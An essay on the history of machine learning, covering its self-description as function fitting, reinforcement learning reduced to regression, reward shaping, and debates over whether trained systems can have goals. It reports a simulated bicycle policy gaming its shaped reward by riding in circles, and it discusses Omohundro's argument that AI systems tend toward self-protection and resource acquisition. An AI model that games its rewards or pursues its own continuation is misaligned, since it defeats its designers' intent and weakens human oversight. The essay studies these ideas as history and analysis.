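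What a textbook covers is weak evidence of what its author believed and weaker evidence of what its readers believed, so these three books don't show that the field forgot about agents between 1997 and 2006. They are by different people with different aims, and there are ordinary reasons to leave a subject out. Reinforcement learning needs its own apparatus of states, policies and long-run reward, and from 1998 a reader could get all of it from Sutton and Barto. *A Brief History of Statistical Learning* (James, 2013) describes statistical learning as a subfield of statistics concerned with supervised and unsupervised modelling and prediction. (Unsupervised learning looks for structure, such as clusters, in data without correct answers.) By that definition, Hastie and his co-authors were keeping to their subject.

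It is better evidence of what readers had encountered. Someone could work through either of the later books and become very good at machine learning without ever having to write down a policy.

### "Learning" means "fitting"

Around this time Robert Tibshirani wrote a joke glossary translating machine learning terms into statistical ones. "Weights" become "parameters", "learning" becomes "fitting", "generalization" becomes "test set performance", and "supervised learning" becomes "regression/classification". Other entries cover the size of a large grant ($1,000,000 in machine learning, $50,000 in statistics) and where each field holds its meetings (Utah or the French Alps for machine learning, Las Vegas in August for statistics).

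The glossary's joke is that one group does what the other does, but with grander words and more money. Brendan O'Connor read it partly that way when he reproduced it on his blog. O'Connor (2008), in *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!*, called "neural network" a "highly deceptive term" for stacked linear functions with an overhyped training method. Some readers correctly objected in the comments that the functions aren't linear, and that new ways of training deep networks were bringing the method back.

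The glossary O'Connor printed has no row for reward, policy or agent. He did mention reinforcement learning, listing it with two other "non-traditional settings" where what matters is how the learner gets access to information. So he knew what set it apart but thought of it as an exception. A year later he added a note at the top of the post saying he now believed much less of it. The post is better evidence of how people in the field joked and grumbled than of any settled doctrine.

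As a translation, "fitting" is accurate even for the can-collecting robot, but it leaves out the robot's influence on its own data.

In *Rise of the Machines* (2013), Larry Wasserman, a statistician who also worked with his university's machine learning department, defined both statistics and machine learning as "the science of learning from data" and called them "identical in intent". He told statisticians to feel blessed that "a second group of Statisticians" had appeared.

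Wasserman did think that statisticians and machine learning researchers had different standards for solving a problem. Suppose some data come from a mixture of several bell curves and the task is to recover the curves. Statisticians regarded this as solved, because they had a formula for the best answer and a standard procedure for computing it. Wasserman pointed out that the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best answer, and called it "a shot in the dark". Machine learning researchers used a standard set by Valiant's theory. For them, Wasserman wrote, a solution meant an algorithm that provably finishes in reasonable time, with a theorem stating how many observations it needs to get within a given distance of the truth.

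Wasserman also listed topics that machine learning dominated and statisticians mostly ignored, to their detriment. The list includes deep learning, online learning (in which data arrive one at a time) and sequential game theory. It omits reinforcement learning, even though he was trying to show his colleagues what they were missing. He was writing about topics to which he thought statistics had much to offer, so the omission may be weak evidence of how he ranked other topics.

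By 2015, researchers usually presented reinforcement learning as a third branch of machine learning, alongside supervised and unsupervised learning, and explained it as learning a control strategy for an agent in an unknown environment. Supervised methods were still the most widely used, and researchers still typically described them as learning a function from $x$ to $y$. The same survey could contain both descriptions a page apart. Anyone who wanted to think about a system as an agent had the vocabulary to do so, but first had to classify the system as reinforcement learning.

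### What the description was good for

Breiman thought the older culture in statistics had let people fool themselves. In one of his examples, a well-known member of a university statistics department tested for sex discrimination in the faculty's salaries by fitting a linear regression with gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The weight on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that the analyst had concentrated on the model without asking whether the data could answer the question or whether a linear model was suitable. He did not argue that there was no discrimination. Standard tests might not have shown that a linear model was unsuitable, either. When Breiman simulated data in seven dimensions and made the true relationship more and more curved, the tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature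 was extreme.

Loss on held-out data is a more reliable measure of a model than loss on the data used to fit it. Suppose we add a third point, (3, 3), to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) from the earlier example, and hold back a fourth, (4, 4). The best straight-line fit to the first three is $y = 1.67 + 0.5x$, with an average squared loss of about 0.06. The parabola $y = 2.5x - 0.5x^2$ passes through all three exactly, so its loss is zero and it looks like the better model. At $x = 4$, however, the line predicts 3.67 and the parabola predicts 2, so their squared errors on the held-out point are 0.11 and 4.

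Testing a function on one held-out point proves little, so Breiman held back 5,000 compounds. The procedure works for any function, however complicated, and researchers can use it without understanding the function. It also gave them a way to admit failure, as Breiman did in his work on ozone. In 2001 he complained that estimates of accuracy on held-out data were rare in a leading statistics journal. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) reported that they had become commonplace in statistics publications.

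The theory went further and gave guarantees in advance. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe its motive as partly philosophical: to find out what entitles anybody to draw valid conclusions from data. One of the neatest results concerns Vapnik's support vector machines. For two classes that a flat boundary can separate, the method puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Those nearest examples are the support vectors, and they alone determine where the boundary goes. For $N$ training examples, Vapnik proved that

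$$\text{expected error on new cases} \;\leq\; \frac{\text{expected number of support vectors}}{N-1}$$

With 1,001 examples and 50 support vectors on average, the expected error is at most 5%.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. If a training example is not a support vector, removing it and refitting leaves the boundary where it was, with the example still on the correct side. So if each example is left out in turn, the method can misclassify only support vectors. The examples are assumed to come independently from one source, so a left-out example is as good a test as a new one. Breiman called this i.i.d. assumption "the one assumption made in the theory".

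Vapnik also advised against solving a harder problem than the one you have. A program can tell a handwritten 4 from a 9 by learning the boundary between them, without a full account of how people write numerals. This was good advice when data were scarce, and it also discouraged speculation. When a program misread 0.7% of 50,000 test digits, which was close to human performance, researchers could report an impressive and precise result without claiming that the program understood numbers or wanted to get them right.

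But the maxim applies only after somebody has chosen the problem. The agency in Los Angeles forecast ozone because it wanted fewer people to breathe bad air. Predicting ozone is easier than working out which warnings would do the most good, so Vapnik's advice favours it as long as the prediction is all that anybody needs. When the output matters only for its effects, the easier problem may be the wrong one, and a low test error won't show this.

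### Who was writing, and who objected

Statisticians wrote most of these descriptions of machine learning, including Breiman's, Wasserman's, the glossary and *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Breiman and Wasserman were trying to persuade other statisticians to take machine learning researchers seriously, which gave them a reason to stress what the two groups shared. Roboticists or game programmers asked to describe machine learning in 2005 would probably have said more about agents. Bishop's book is the best evidence that people inside machine learning taught it in much the same way as the statisticians described it, though its title puts pattern recognition before machine learning.

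The field had internal critics too. Langley, who had warned in 1997 that it was drifting away from building complete agents, published *The changing science of machine learning* (2011) in the field's leading journal, *Machine Learning*. The journal featured the essay among the Editor's Choice articles it made free to read for its 25th anniversary, according to the data-mining news site KDnuggets (2011). In *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-like Learning*, Langley (2022) was still calling for systems that learn as people do, with mathematics and driving as test cases. He contrasted this with "statistical induction over massive training sets". He complained that machine learning had lost touch with psychology and learned inefficiently, a criticism that would apply equally to a game-playing agent that needs millions of games.

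Cristianini (2014) suggests how a narrow self-description could spread without anyone arguing for it. Nello Cristianini, a computer scientist at Bristol, studied the contents of the longest-running conference series in artificial intelligence, using Thomas Kuhn's idea that a scientific community works within a paradigm, a shared set of assumptions and values. Newcomers mostly pick these up from success stories, from which they learn what counts as a good question and a good answer. If that is right, students may have learned more from Bishop's curve than from any definition, since a student whose course contains only examples of prediction doesn't need to be told that learning means prediction. This makes the textbooks somewhat better evidence than a list of their omissions would suggest, although it doesn't show that any particular student found agents harder to recognise afterwards.

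Cristianini later described the turn to data as a series of shortcuts. AIhub's *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which summarises that work, grants that much of the field's progress would have been impossible without them. But methods that are harmless in one domain can cause problems in another. For example, reading cheques and forecasting ozone use the same mathematics, but only the forecast can affect the outcome it predicts.

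Cristianini did not think that the statistical approach had abandoned agents, however. In a later book chapter, he says that researchers gave up trying to capture what makes things intelligent and settled for purposeful behaviour, which they obtained by exploiting statistical patterns in data. In his account, this produced a class of autonomous agents, which recommender systems represent better than programs that prove theorems. Engineers usually posed recommendation as a prediction problem, in which the system used a record of which users had liked which products to guess what else a user might like. Both descriptions could be true of the same system, but a recommender that only guesses what people will like does not yet choose suggestions based on how those suggestions will change people's tastes.

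## Sequential decisions treated as regression and classification, 1998 to 2012

Researchers in reinforcement learning also recast choosing as prediction in these years, but they started from problems they knew were sequential. They turned these problems into regression and classification so they could use methods that statisticians and machine learning researchers had been improving since the 1980s.

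Since a reward doesn't supply the right answers that regression needs, researchers had to compute the answers themselves.

### Fitted Q-iteration

The clearest example is a method that Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, named fitted Q-iteration. It starts from a fixed collection of recorded transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, each consisting of a state, the action taken in it, the reward that followed and the next state. Anything could have chosen the actions, including a random number generator. From these records the method estimates $Q(s, a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. It works as follows:

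1. Set $Q_0(s, a) = 0$ for every state and action.
2. For each recorded transition, compute a target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s', a')$, where $Q_{k-1}$ is the function from the previous pass.
3. Run an ordinary regression with $(s, a)$ as the input and $y$ as the answer. The fitted function is $Q_k$.
4. Go back to step 2 and repeat for a chosen number of passes.

On the first pass the targets are the recorded rewards, so $Q_1$ predicts only the next reward. $Q_2$ takes two steps into account, $Q_3$ three, and so on. The final policy picks the action with the highest $Q_k(s, a)$ in the current state.

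The can-collecting robot makes a convenient example. Suppose that its records hold six transitions and that $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Recorded transition | Times seen | Reward | Next battery level | Target, pass 1 | Target, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches on a high battery | 1 | 2 | high | 2 | 3.8 |
| Recharges on a low battery | 1 | 0 | high | 0 | 1.8 |
| Searches on a low battery and gets away with it | 3 | 2 | low | 2 | 2.68 |
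| Searches on a low battery and runs flat | 1 | −3 | high | −3 | −1.2 |

With so few states and actions, the regression averages the targets for each state-action pair. After the first pass, searching on a low battery is worth (2 + 2 + 2 − 3)/4 = 0.75 and recharging is worth 0, so the robot would search. On the second pass, the target for recharging becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the best action on a high battery is worth 2. Searching on a low battery now averages 1.71, so the robot would recharge. After a third pass, recharging is worth 3.42 and searching is worth 2.82.

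Each pass is the kind of fitting that Hastie and his co-authors taught. Somebody who saw only the inputs and target numbers from one pass couldn't tell it from a regression on house prices. But the resulting policy recharges for the sake of later reward, because the researchers' formula recomputes the targets before every pass to account for that reward. Calling the whole procedure "only regression" is therefore misleading, even though the description is true of each pass.

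### A bicycle, learned from a thousand falls

Ernst and his colleagues tried the method on a simulated bicycle, a test problem from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). Every hundredth of a second, the program chose how to push the handlebars and shift the rider's weight. The reward was −1 when the bicycle fell, defined as leaning more than 12 degrees, and 0 at every step before that.

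The records came from 1,000 bicycle rides with randomly chosen actions. They held about 98,000 transitions, so the average ride ended within a second. A classifier trained to copy these actions would have produced rides that ended just as quickly. After 300 passes of fitted Q-iteration, the policy kept the bicycle upright for the full 500 seconds in all 90 test rides. The regression method was an ensemble of 50 randomised decision trees, closely related to Breiman's forests. Single decision trees trained on the same data never produced a successful ride.

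To train a policy that could also steer the bicycle to a destination, Ernst and colleagues added a reward for turning the frame towards a chosen direction, equal to 0.1 times the reduction in the angle (in radians). The policy then steered the bicycle to within two metres of a target a kilometre away in all 90 test rides.

The result depended heavily on the numbers in the reward. When the researchers multiplied the angle by 1 instead of 0.1, the bicycle soon crashed, because the policy turned so sharply that it lost balance. A half turn then earned about 3.1 in total, while the penalty for a fall was still only 1. Lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.98 to 0.95 also led to quick crashes. At 100 steps per second, this reduced the weight of a fall one second ahead from $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$ to $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$.

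Between passes 230 and 240, the policy's average return rose from 0.00156 to 0.00179, while the number of rides that reached the target fell from 90 to 62. The researchers wanted the bicycle to arrive, but they rewarded it for facing the right way and staying upright, so the policy could improve on its training objective while reaching the target less often. They called the drop "contrary to intuition" and found that such drops tended to disappear with more data. They treated it as a matter of experimental technique, which was reasonable for a simulated bicycle.

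### Reinforcement learning as classification

Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr had used classifiers for a similar purpose in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification* (2003). Their method needs a simulator that can start from any state. The method tries each possible action from a given state, follows the current policy afterwards, and averages the returns over several runs. If one action clearly does best, the state becomes a training input with that action as its label. A classifier trained on many such pairs becomes the new policy, and the procedure repeats with it.

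Lagoudakis and Parr's approach could use one of Vapnik's support vector machines as the classifier, and they tested it on balancing a pendulum and riding a bicycle. A standard classifier counts every wrong label as one mistake, even though some wrong actions have almost no effect and others make the bicycle fall.

By this time researchers called the general strategy "reduction". Ernst and his colleagues described their algorithm as a reduction of reinforcement learning to a sequence of regression tasks, and cited several other reductions. In an earlier paper, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel had classified existing reinforcement learning methods by how they used supervised learning. Some methods used it to learn how the environment responds to actions and then planned with the result, while others used it incrementally as experience came in. *Decision and regression tree ensemble methods and their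 applications in automatic learning* (Wehenkel, 2005) presented the work to a wider audience, with reinforcement learning and image classification as two applications of tree ensembles.

This work fits the claim that the statistical description was dominant. It fits poorly with the claim that this description delayed recognition of agency, because the researchers wrote about agents and control policies throughout and used regression as a component of their methods.

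### Targets without a teacher

The reductions have limits, and people in the field understood why. Barto and Dietterich pointed out that methods like these are not truly supervised learning, since no teacher supplies the target values. The learner computes them from its own earlier estimates, so an error in one pass carries into the targets of the next.

With some regression methods these errors feed on each other until the estimates grow without limit. Decision trees are safe from this, for a simple reason. A tree predicts the average of the training targets in one region, so its prediction can't be larger than the largest target. If no reward exceeds $B$ in size, then

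$$\max |Q_k| \leq B + \gamma \max |Q_{k-1}|, \quad \text{and so} \quad \max |Q_k| \leq \frac{B}{1-\gamma}$$

For the can-collecting robot, $B$ is 3 and the limit is 30. This rules out a runaway, but it doesn't make the estimates correct.

Another difficulty is that somebody has to try the actions. Barto and Dietterich compare reinforcement learning to walking around with a mobile phone looking for good reception. The signal indicator shows how good the current spot is, but not whether another is better. Finding the best spot requires comparing several, so the search has to include worse ones. A spam filter's training set avoids this problem because each message comes with its label.

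Fixed records limit what any regression can find in them. Ernst and his colleagues showed this with the Acrobot, a hanging robot arm with two links and a motor only at the joint between them, which has to swing itself upright. When they collected data with random actions, only 21 of 2,000 attempts reached the upright position, and the best policy they could fit scored 0.0107. They then collected data in 20 rounds of 100 attempts, refitting after each round and usually choosing the action with the highest estimated value in the latest fit. This produced a fifth fewer transitions, but the best score rose to 0.0447. The improvement came from letting the learner influence its own data, which violates the i.i.d. assumption.

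### How copied behaviour goes wrong

Imitation seems the easiest way to turn acting into supervised learning, because an expert provides the right answers. Pomerleau's road-following network learned this way. Barto and Dietterich warned that a driver trained by imitation could crash even if it was right 99.99% of the time on the states the teacher visited. A driver that makes ten steering decisions a second makes 10,000 in about 17 minutes. At that error rate, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%, and the mistake may take the car somewhere the teacher never went.

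In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage this could do. Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy. Suppose that the copied policy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a rate of at most $\epsilon$, measured on the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

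One factor of $T$ arises because the policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and the other because that mistake may hurt its performance at every remaining step.

Take an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, and count each wrong step as a cost of 1. If errors are independent and one mistake doesn't make the next more likely, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Now suppose that the first error puts the car in unfamiliar territory, so that every later step fails too. Step $t$ goes well only if all of the first $t$ decisions are right, which has probability $0.99^t$, so the expected number of failed steps is

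$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} \left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

Test error on the expert's recorded driving would be 1% in both cases. The bound here is 100, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps. It is more informative when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 and the chained failures come to about 4.9. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises them to about 19, nearly four times as many, so the squared $T$ is not just an artefact of a loose proof.

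Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a fix in 2011. In their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), researchers first train a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The researchers add these new pairs to the old ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the data include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to, along with the expert's actions for getting out of them.

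The guarantee for the best policy produced in this way, given enough rounds, is

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any policy in the family achieves on the data collected over $N$ rounds, so it is measured on states that the learners visited. The number $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The last term stays bounded as the task gets longer.

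If an expert can always recover from a steering slip within five steps, then $u$ is at most about 5. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the main term is 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5, compared with 100 under the earlier bound. But if one slip sends the car over a cliff, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The two error rates may also differ, because copying the expert may be harder in strange situations than in ordinary ones.

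Each round of DAgger is supervised learning, but the policy has to act between rounds and an expert has to remain available, so a stored data set is not enough. About twenty years earlier, Pomerleau had found an easier way around the problem by generating artificial training examples in which the car had strayed from its proper position on the road. His network was a predictor whose outputs changed its later inputs, the situation the delay claim is about. He noticed the problem and dealt with it straight away, although the theory took until 2010 and 2011.

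A program trained to copy an expert driver is also not much of an agent in the sense used here. Its steering affects where the car goes, but its training objective rewards only agreement with the expert, even when the expert steers into a ditch. Fitted Q-iteration starts with worse data but produces a policy that is closer to an agent, because it selects actions by their estimated consequences. Barto and Dietterich noted that learning from consequences can produce a policy better than the best human expert's, and that human players had changed how they played some backgammon positions after studying Tesauro's program.

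### The bicycle that rode in circles

Learning from consequences can go wrong when the reward is for the wrong thing. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted their bicycle to stay upright and also reach a goal. A learner rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it receives any reward, so they added rewards along the way. This is called shaping, a term from animal training.

In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around the starting point. The program earned a reward on the half of each circle that brought the bicycle closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

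Klassen's lecture slides reduce the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last position into the goal gives 100. To encourage the learner to move toward the goal, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward between positions. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the learner can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by going to the goal.

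The remedy in this small example is to charge 3 for a step back as well. Going forward and back then loses 2, exactly as it did before there was a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

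$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along any run that starts in state $s_0$, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total bonus depends only on where the run started, so the bonuses change the return of every policy from that state by the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which is best, therefore stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between states will change the best policy in some environment.

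The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, which would make learning easy. But the learner is trying to find that value, so designers use a guess. In one of the paper's experiments, a learner had to cross a grid with a reward of −1 for each step, and its moves went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The guess was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

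The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy for the original reward unchanged, even if that reward poorly expressed what the designer wanted. It doesn't guarantee that shaping will help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) report in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the method is still in common use, but that how well it guides exploration depends on the learner's initial estimates and the size of the original rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a simulated running humanoid, reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics had relied on simpler bonuses that lack the theorem's guarantee.

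### A wrong goal or a bug?

Randløv and Alstrøm readily used the language of agency. They wrote of a learning agent that "has to solve two problems at the same time", and said that reinforcement learning had borrowed ideas from behavioural psychology for such cases. But they attributed the circles to the reward function, which had "actually rewarded" this behaviour. Ng and colleagues wrote of well-known "bugs" in reward shaping procedures. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002) tested changing bonuses on a simulated walking robot and described shaping as a way to encourage or discourage behaviours.

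So they talked about agents but diagnosed a design error, and they were right. The designers intended the bicycle to reach the goal, but the training objective rewarded it for approaching the goal, and the policy learned the rewarded behavior. To find a learned aim that differed from both the intent and the training objective, they would have had to change the circumstances after training, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Nobody had an obvious reason to do that, because the reward already explained the bicycle's failure.

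The case is poor evidence for the confusion claim, because these researchers didn't find it odd to say that a learning system pursued something other than what its designers wanted. They did treat this as an isolated fault that could be fixed on its own, and the elegance of the fix may have encouraged that view. The theorem shows which bonuses are safe to add to a correct reward. It doesn't show how to tell whether a reward is correct for a task more complicated than crossing a grid, a question that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took up in 2017.

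### How large a part of the field this was

The 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, received about 900 submissions, and the organisers published a count by primary topic. Reinforcement learning came first with 66 papers, ahead of supervised learning with 52 and clustering with 51. One reader commented that they hadn't realised the area was so active.

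The ranking reflects the labels as much as the research, because most reinforcement learning papers were under one heading, while supervised learning papers were spread over many. Kernel methods had 46 papers, ensemble methods 19, structured output prediction 18 and large-margin methods 8. Not all of these were about supervised learning, but adding them to the 52 gives 143, more than twice the number for reinforcement learning. Some work on sequential decisions was also under other headings, including robotics, game playing, and planning and control, but each of these had fewer than five papers.

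About 7% of submissions is a respectable share, and it shows that machine learning researchers had not forgotten about agents by 2012. It doesn't show whether the share was rising or falling, and comparisons with earlier years would be difficult because, as one of the organisers explained, the topic headings changed in name and meaning from year to year. The reader's surprise is a single remark, but it suggests that someone could follow the field closely enough to read its submission statistics and still think of reinforcement learning as a minor area.

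Students at some universities would have had a different impression. In March 2010, Cambridge's machine learning course spent three lectures on reinforcement learning. Ghahramani and Rasmussen (2010), in *Lecture 14, 15, 16*, began by asking students to imagine a creature ("human/animal/machine") that receives sensory inputs, takes actions and gets rewards. Both were known for statistical work on learning from data, and they presented reinforcement learning as computer science's name for what statisticians call Bayesian sequential decision theory and engineers call optimal control.

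The two statistically minded teachers wrote in their slides that "the goal of the creature is to maximise the rewards it receives". They were comfortable talking about a machine's goal, but they meant the training objective, which the lecturer writes down at the start. A student could follow all three lectures without encountering the question of whether a trained system might end up with a different aim.

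## Why talk of machine goals sounded confused, 2008 to 2015

Some people outside machine learning courses were already asking what goals a trained system might end up with. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a capable machine with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and improve its own design, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. The Singularity Institute, a small research nonprofit in California, warned that such a machine could destroy humanity. Many AI researchers thought this was wrong, and some thought it was confused.

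### A function has no preferences

The fitted-function description suggests a short argument for calling it a confusion:

1. A trained model is a function from inputs to outputs.
2. A function has no preferences.
3. The loss looks like a goal, but it belongs to the training procedure, and the model never uses it.
4. So the phrase "what the machine wants" refers to nothing.

The conclusion is right about a program that reads digits on cheques, which takes one image, returns one digit and stops. But the argument is supposed to cover every trained model, and its premises don't support a claim that broad.

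A trained model is a function, but so is the can-collecting robot's policy. Somebody could in principle list every chess position with the move a particular grandmaster would play. That list would also be a function, and it wouldn't show that the grandmaster doesn't care about winning.

Whether a function can have preferences depends on what a preference is. If it's a feeling, probably nothing built by 2015 had one. But Omohundro's argument requires only a system that reliably picks some outcomes over others. The can-collecting robot meets that standard after fitted Q-iteration, because it takes whichever action has the higher estimated return. It's therefore fair to say that it prefers to recharge when its battery is low.

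The premise that the loss is not part of the running program is false for programs that plan while they run. Samuel's checkers program looked ahead and compared scores during the game, so the score it was maximizing was part of the program. The premise is true of a model that only applies what it learned in training, but such a model can still have a learned aim. The CoinRun agent did not use its reward after training, yet it still reliably headed for the end of the level.

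A more useful question is whether different consequences would have produced a different function. In the robot's records, one low-battery search in four ran the battery flat. After many passes of fitted Q-iteration, recharging settles at a value of 18 and searching at 17.4, so the robot recharges. Now suppose that all four searches had succeeded. Recharging is still worth 18, but searching is now worth 20, and the retrained robot searches. The policy depends on what its actions lead to. The cheque reader is different: the bank could start burning every cheque on which the program reads a 7, and retraining on the same labelled images would still produce the same program. (Researchers later built a formal definition of agency around a similar test.)

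So the argument works for a fixed classifier that handles each input once, but fails for a policy trained on the consequences of its actions. It makes sense to ask whether such a policy has a particular aim, and experiments could help to answer that, but the argument's failure doesn't show that it has one. Around 2010 most learning systems in practical use were closer to the cheque reader, so the conclusion was right for them, but it would have been a mistake to extend it to machines that nobody had built yet.

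### What researchers told Alexander Kruel

One of the best records of what researchers thought is a set of email interviews by Alexander Kruel, published from 2011 to 2013 (Gyrodiot 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Kruel contributed to LessWrong, a discussion site where many people took the Singularity Institute seriously. He interviewed 37 people, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* concludes that most of them found human extinction from AI implausible.

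The interviews are limited evidence. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists the standard questions, which were about dates and probabilities. None was about whether a machine could have goals, so respondents who discussed this did so unprompted. The sample also wasn't representative of machine learning researchers. Of the 27 participants whom AI Impacts classified, 10 worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do most of what human minds can. AGI research was then a small part of the field.

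William Uther came closest to arguing from the nature of models. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, he told Kruel that most researchers were working on AI "as a tool" and were building "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation". A human helper has their own goals and takes time to persuade, but with an AI, Uther said, all the intelligence would be "working towards your goals without argument".

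Uther's view differed slightly from the claim that a function can't want anything. He said he knew some approximations to AIXI, a theoretical design for an agent that maximises reward, "quite well". He also expected "Sorcerer's apprentice" problems, where a machine does what someone told it to do, not what they meant. He found these less worrying because the machine wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. A LessWrong reader replied that Uther hadn't thought about how badly a sorcerer's apprentice could go wrong. Uther recognised that the training objective might differ from the designer's intent, but he didn't discuss whether a trained system might learn an aim that matched neither.

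Pat Hayes put the risk of extinction at zero and called the idea ludicrous. He saw no reason why a manufactured system should have ambitions, or feelings about people, unless somebody deliberately gave it some, and as far as he knew nobody was doing that. He pictured a superintelligent question-answerer as an unworldly scholar with no wish to change anything. Hayes was known for representing knowledge in logic, not for statistics. His answer rests on the older assumption that programs contain only what programmers put in them, which doesn't depend on seeing machine learning as function fitting. That assumption is weaker for learning systems than for the hand-written programs Hayes specialised in, because nobody writes out a learned policy.

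Others mostly thought capable machines were a long way off. David Plaisted, in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, said he had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried because the technical problems looked so difficult. Peter Bentley wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Paul Cohen thought a machine able to read and understand text would become vastly more productive within days, weeks or months, but he put the risk near zero because that first step was "well beyond our grasp". None of them said the idea of a machine with goals made no sense.

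Kruel got the impression that many respondents thought AIs wouldn't have drives, and that they saw getting a machine to do anything beyond its explicit programming as part of the problem they still had to solve. His own, better objection was that Omohundro's paper was "tautological", because it started from a machine that pushes every goal to its logical extreme and then deduced that such a machine would be dangerous. He was accepting that machines can have goals and asking why anyone should expect them to have goals of that kind.

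One reader, Steve Rayhawk, made something close to the confusion claim at the time. He suspected that many respondents were thinking of machine learning architectures built to have such a narrow range of possible behaviour that it would be silly to imagine one improving itself. He thought these researchers might suffer from "conceptual myopia" and take progress in AI to mean more refined versions of the same thing. His guess is plausible, and he made it without hindsight. But he was explaining why he wanted Kruel to add a question to the survey, not reporting what any researcher had told him, and he was writing about self-improvement more than about goals.

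### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's oracle

The clearest statement that it is a category mistake to talk about what machines want came from someone outside the field, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity recommender GiveWell. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. Part of it grew out of an exchange, posted by GiveWell (2011), with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute's work.

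Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His main example, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the user the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anybody.

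Karnofsky defined tools and agents by their instructions. Both begin by calculating which action $A$ would maximise some quantity $P$, given the data $D$. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out $A$. Karnofsky wrote that it was a "category error" to describe the tool as wanting something. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool. For instance, IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each. He thought tools "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work.

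Karnofsky's argument resembles the one about functions but rests on a different distinction. A fitted classifier maximises nothing once training is over, whereas Karnofsky's tool maximises $P$ every time somebody uses it. The tool lacks wants only because a person decides whether to act on its answer. Whether it has a goal then depends on the last instruction in the program, which a programmer could change in an afternoon. Karnofsky regarded the ease of separating the calculation from the action as an advantage, and for Google Maps he was probably right.

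The post *Tools versus agents* has a good example of the appeal of tool AI. Somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and it comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan. A tool would show both plans to a person, who would choose the second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he described Karnofsky's tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Here the answer is a plan that somebody may carry out, so the content of the plan matters as much as who executes it. A driver can easily check a route, because all of it fits on a map and the driver understands roads. A plan for curing a disease could have thousands of steps, and any readable summary would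 have to leave most of them out.

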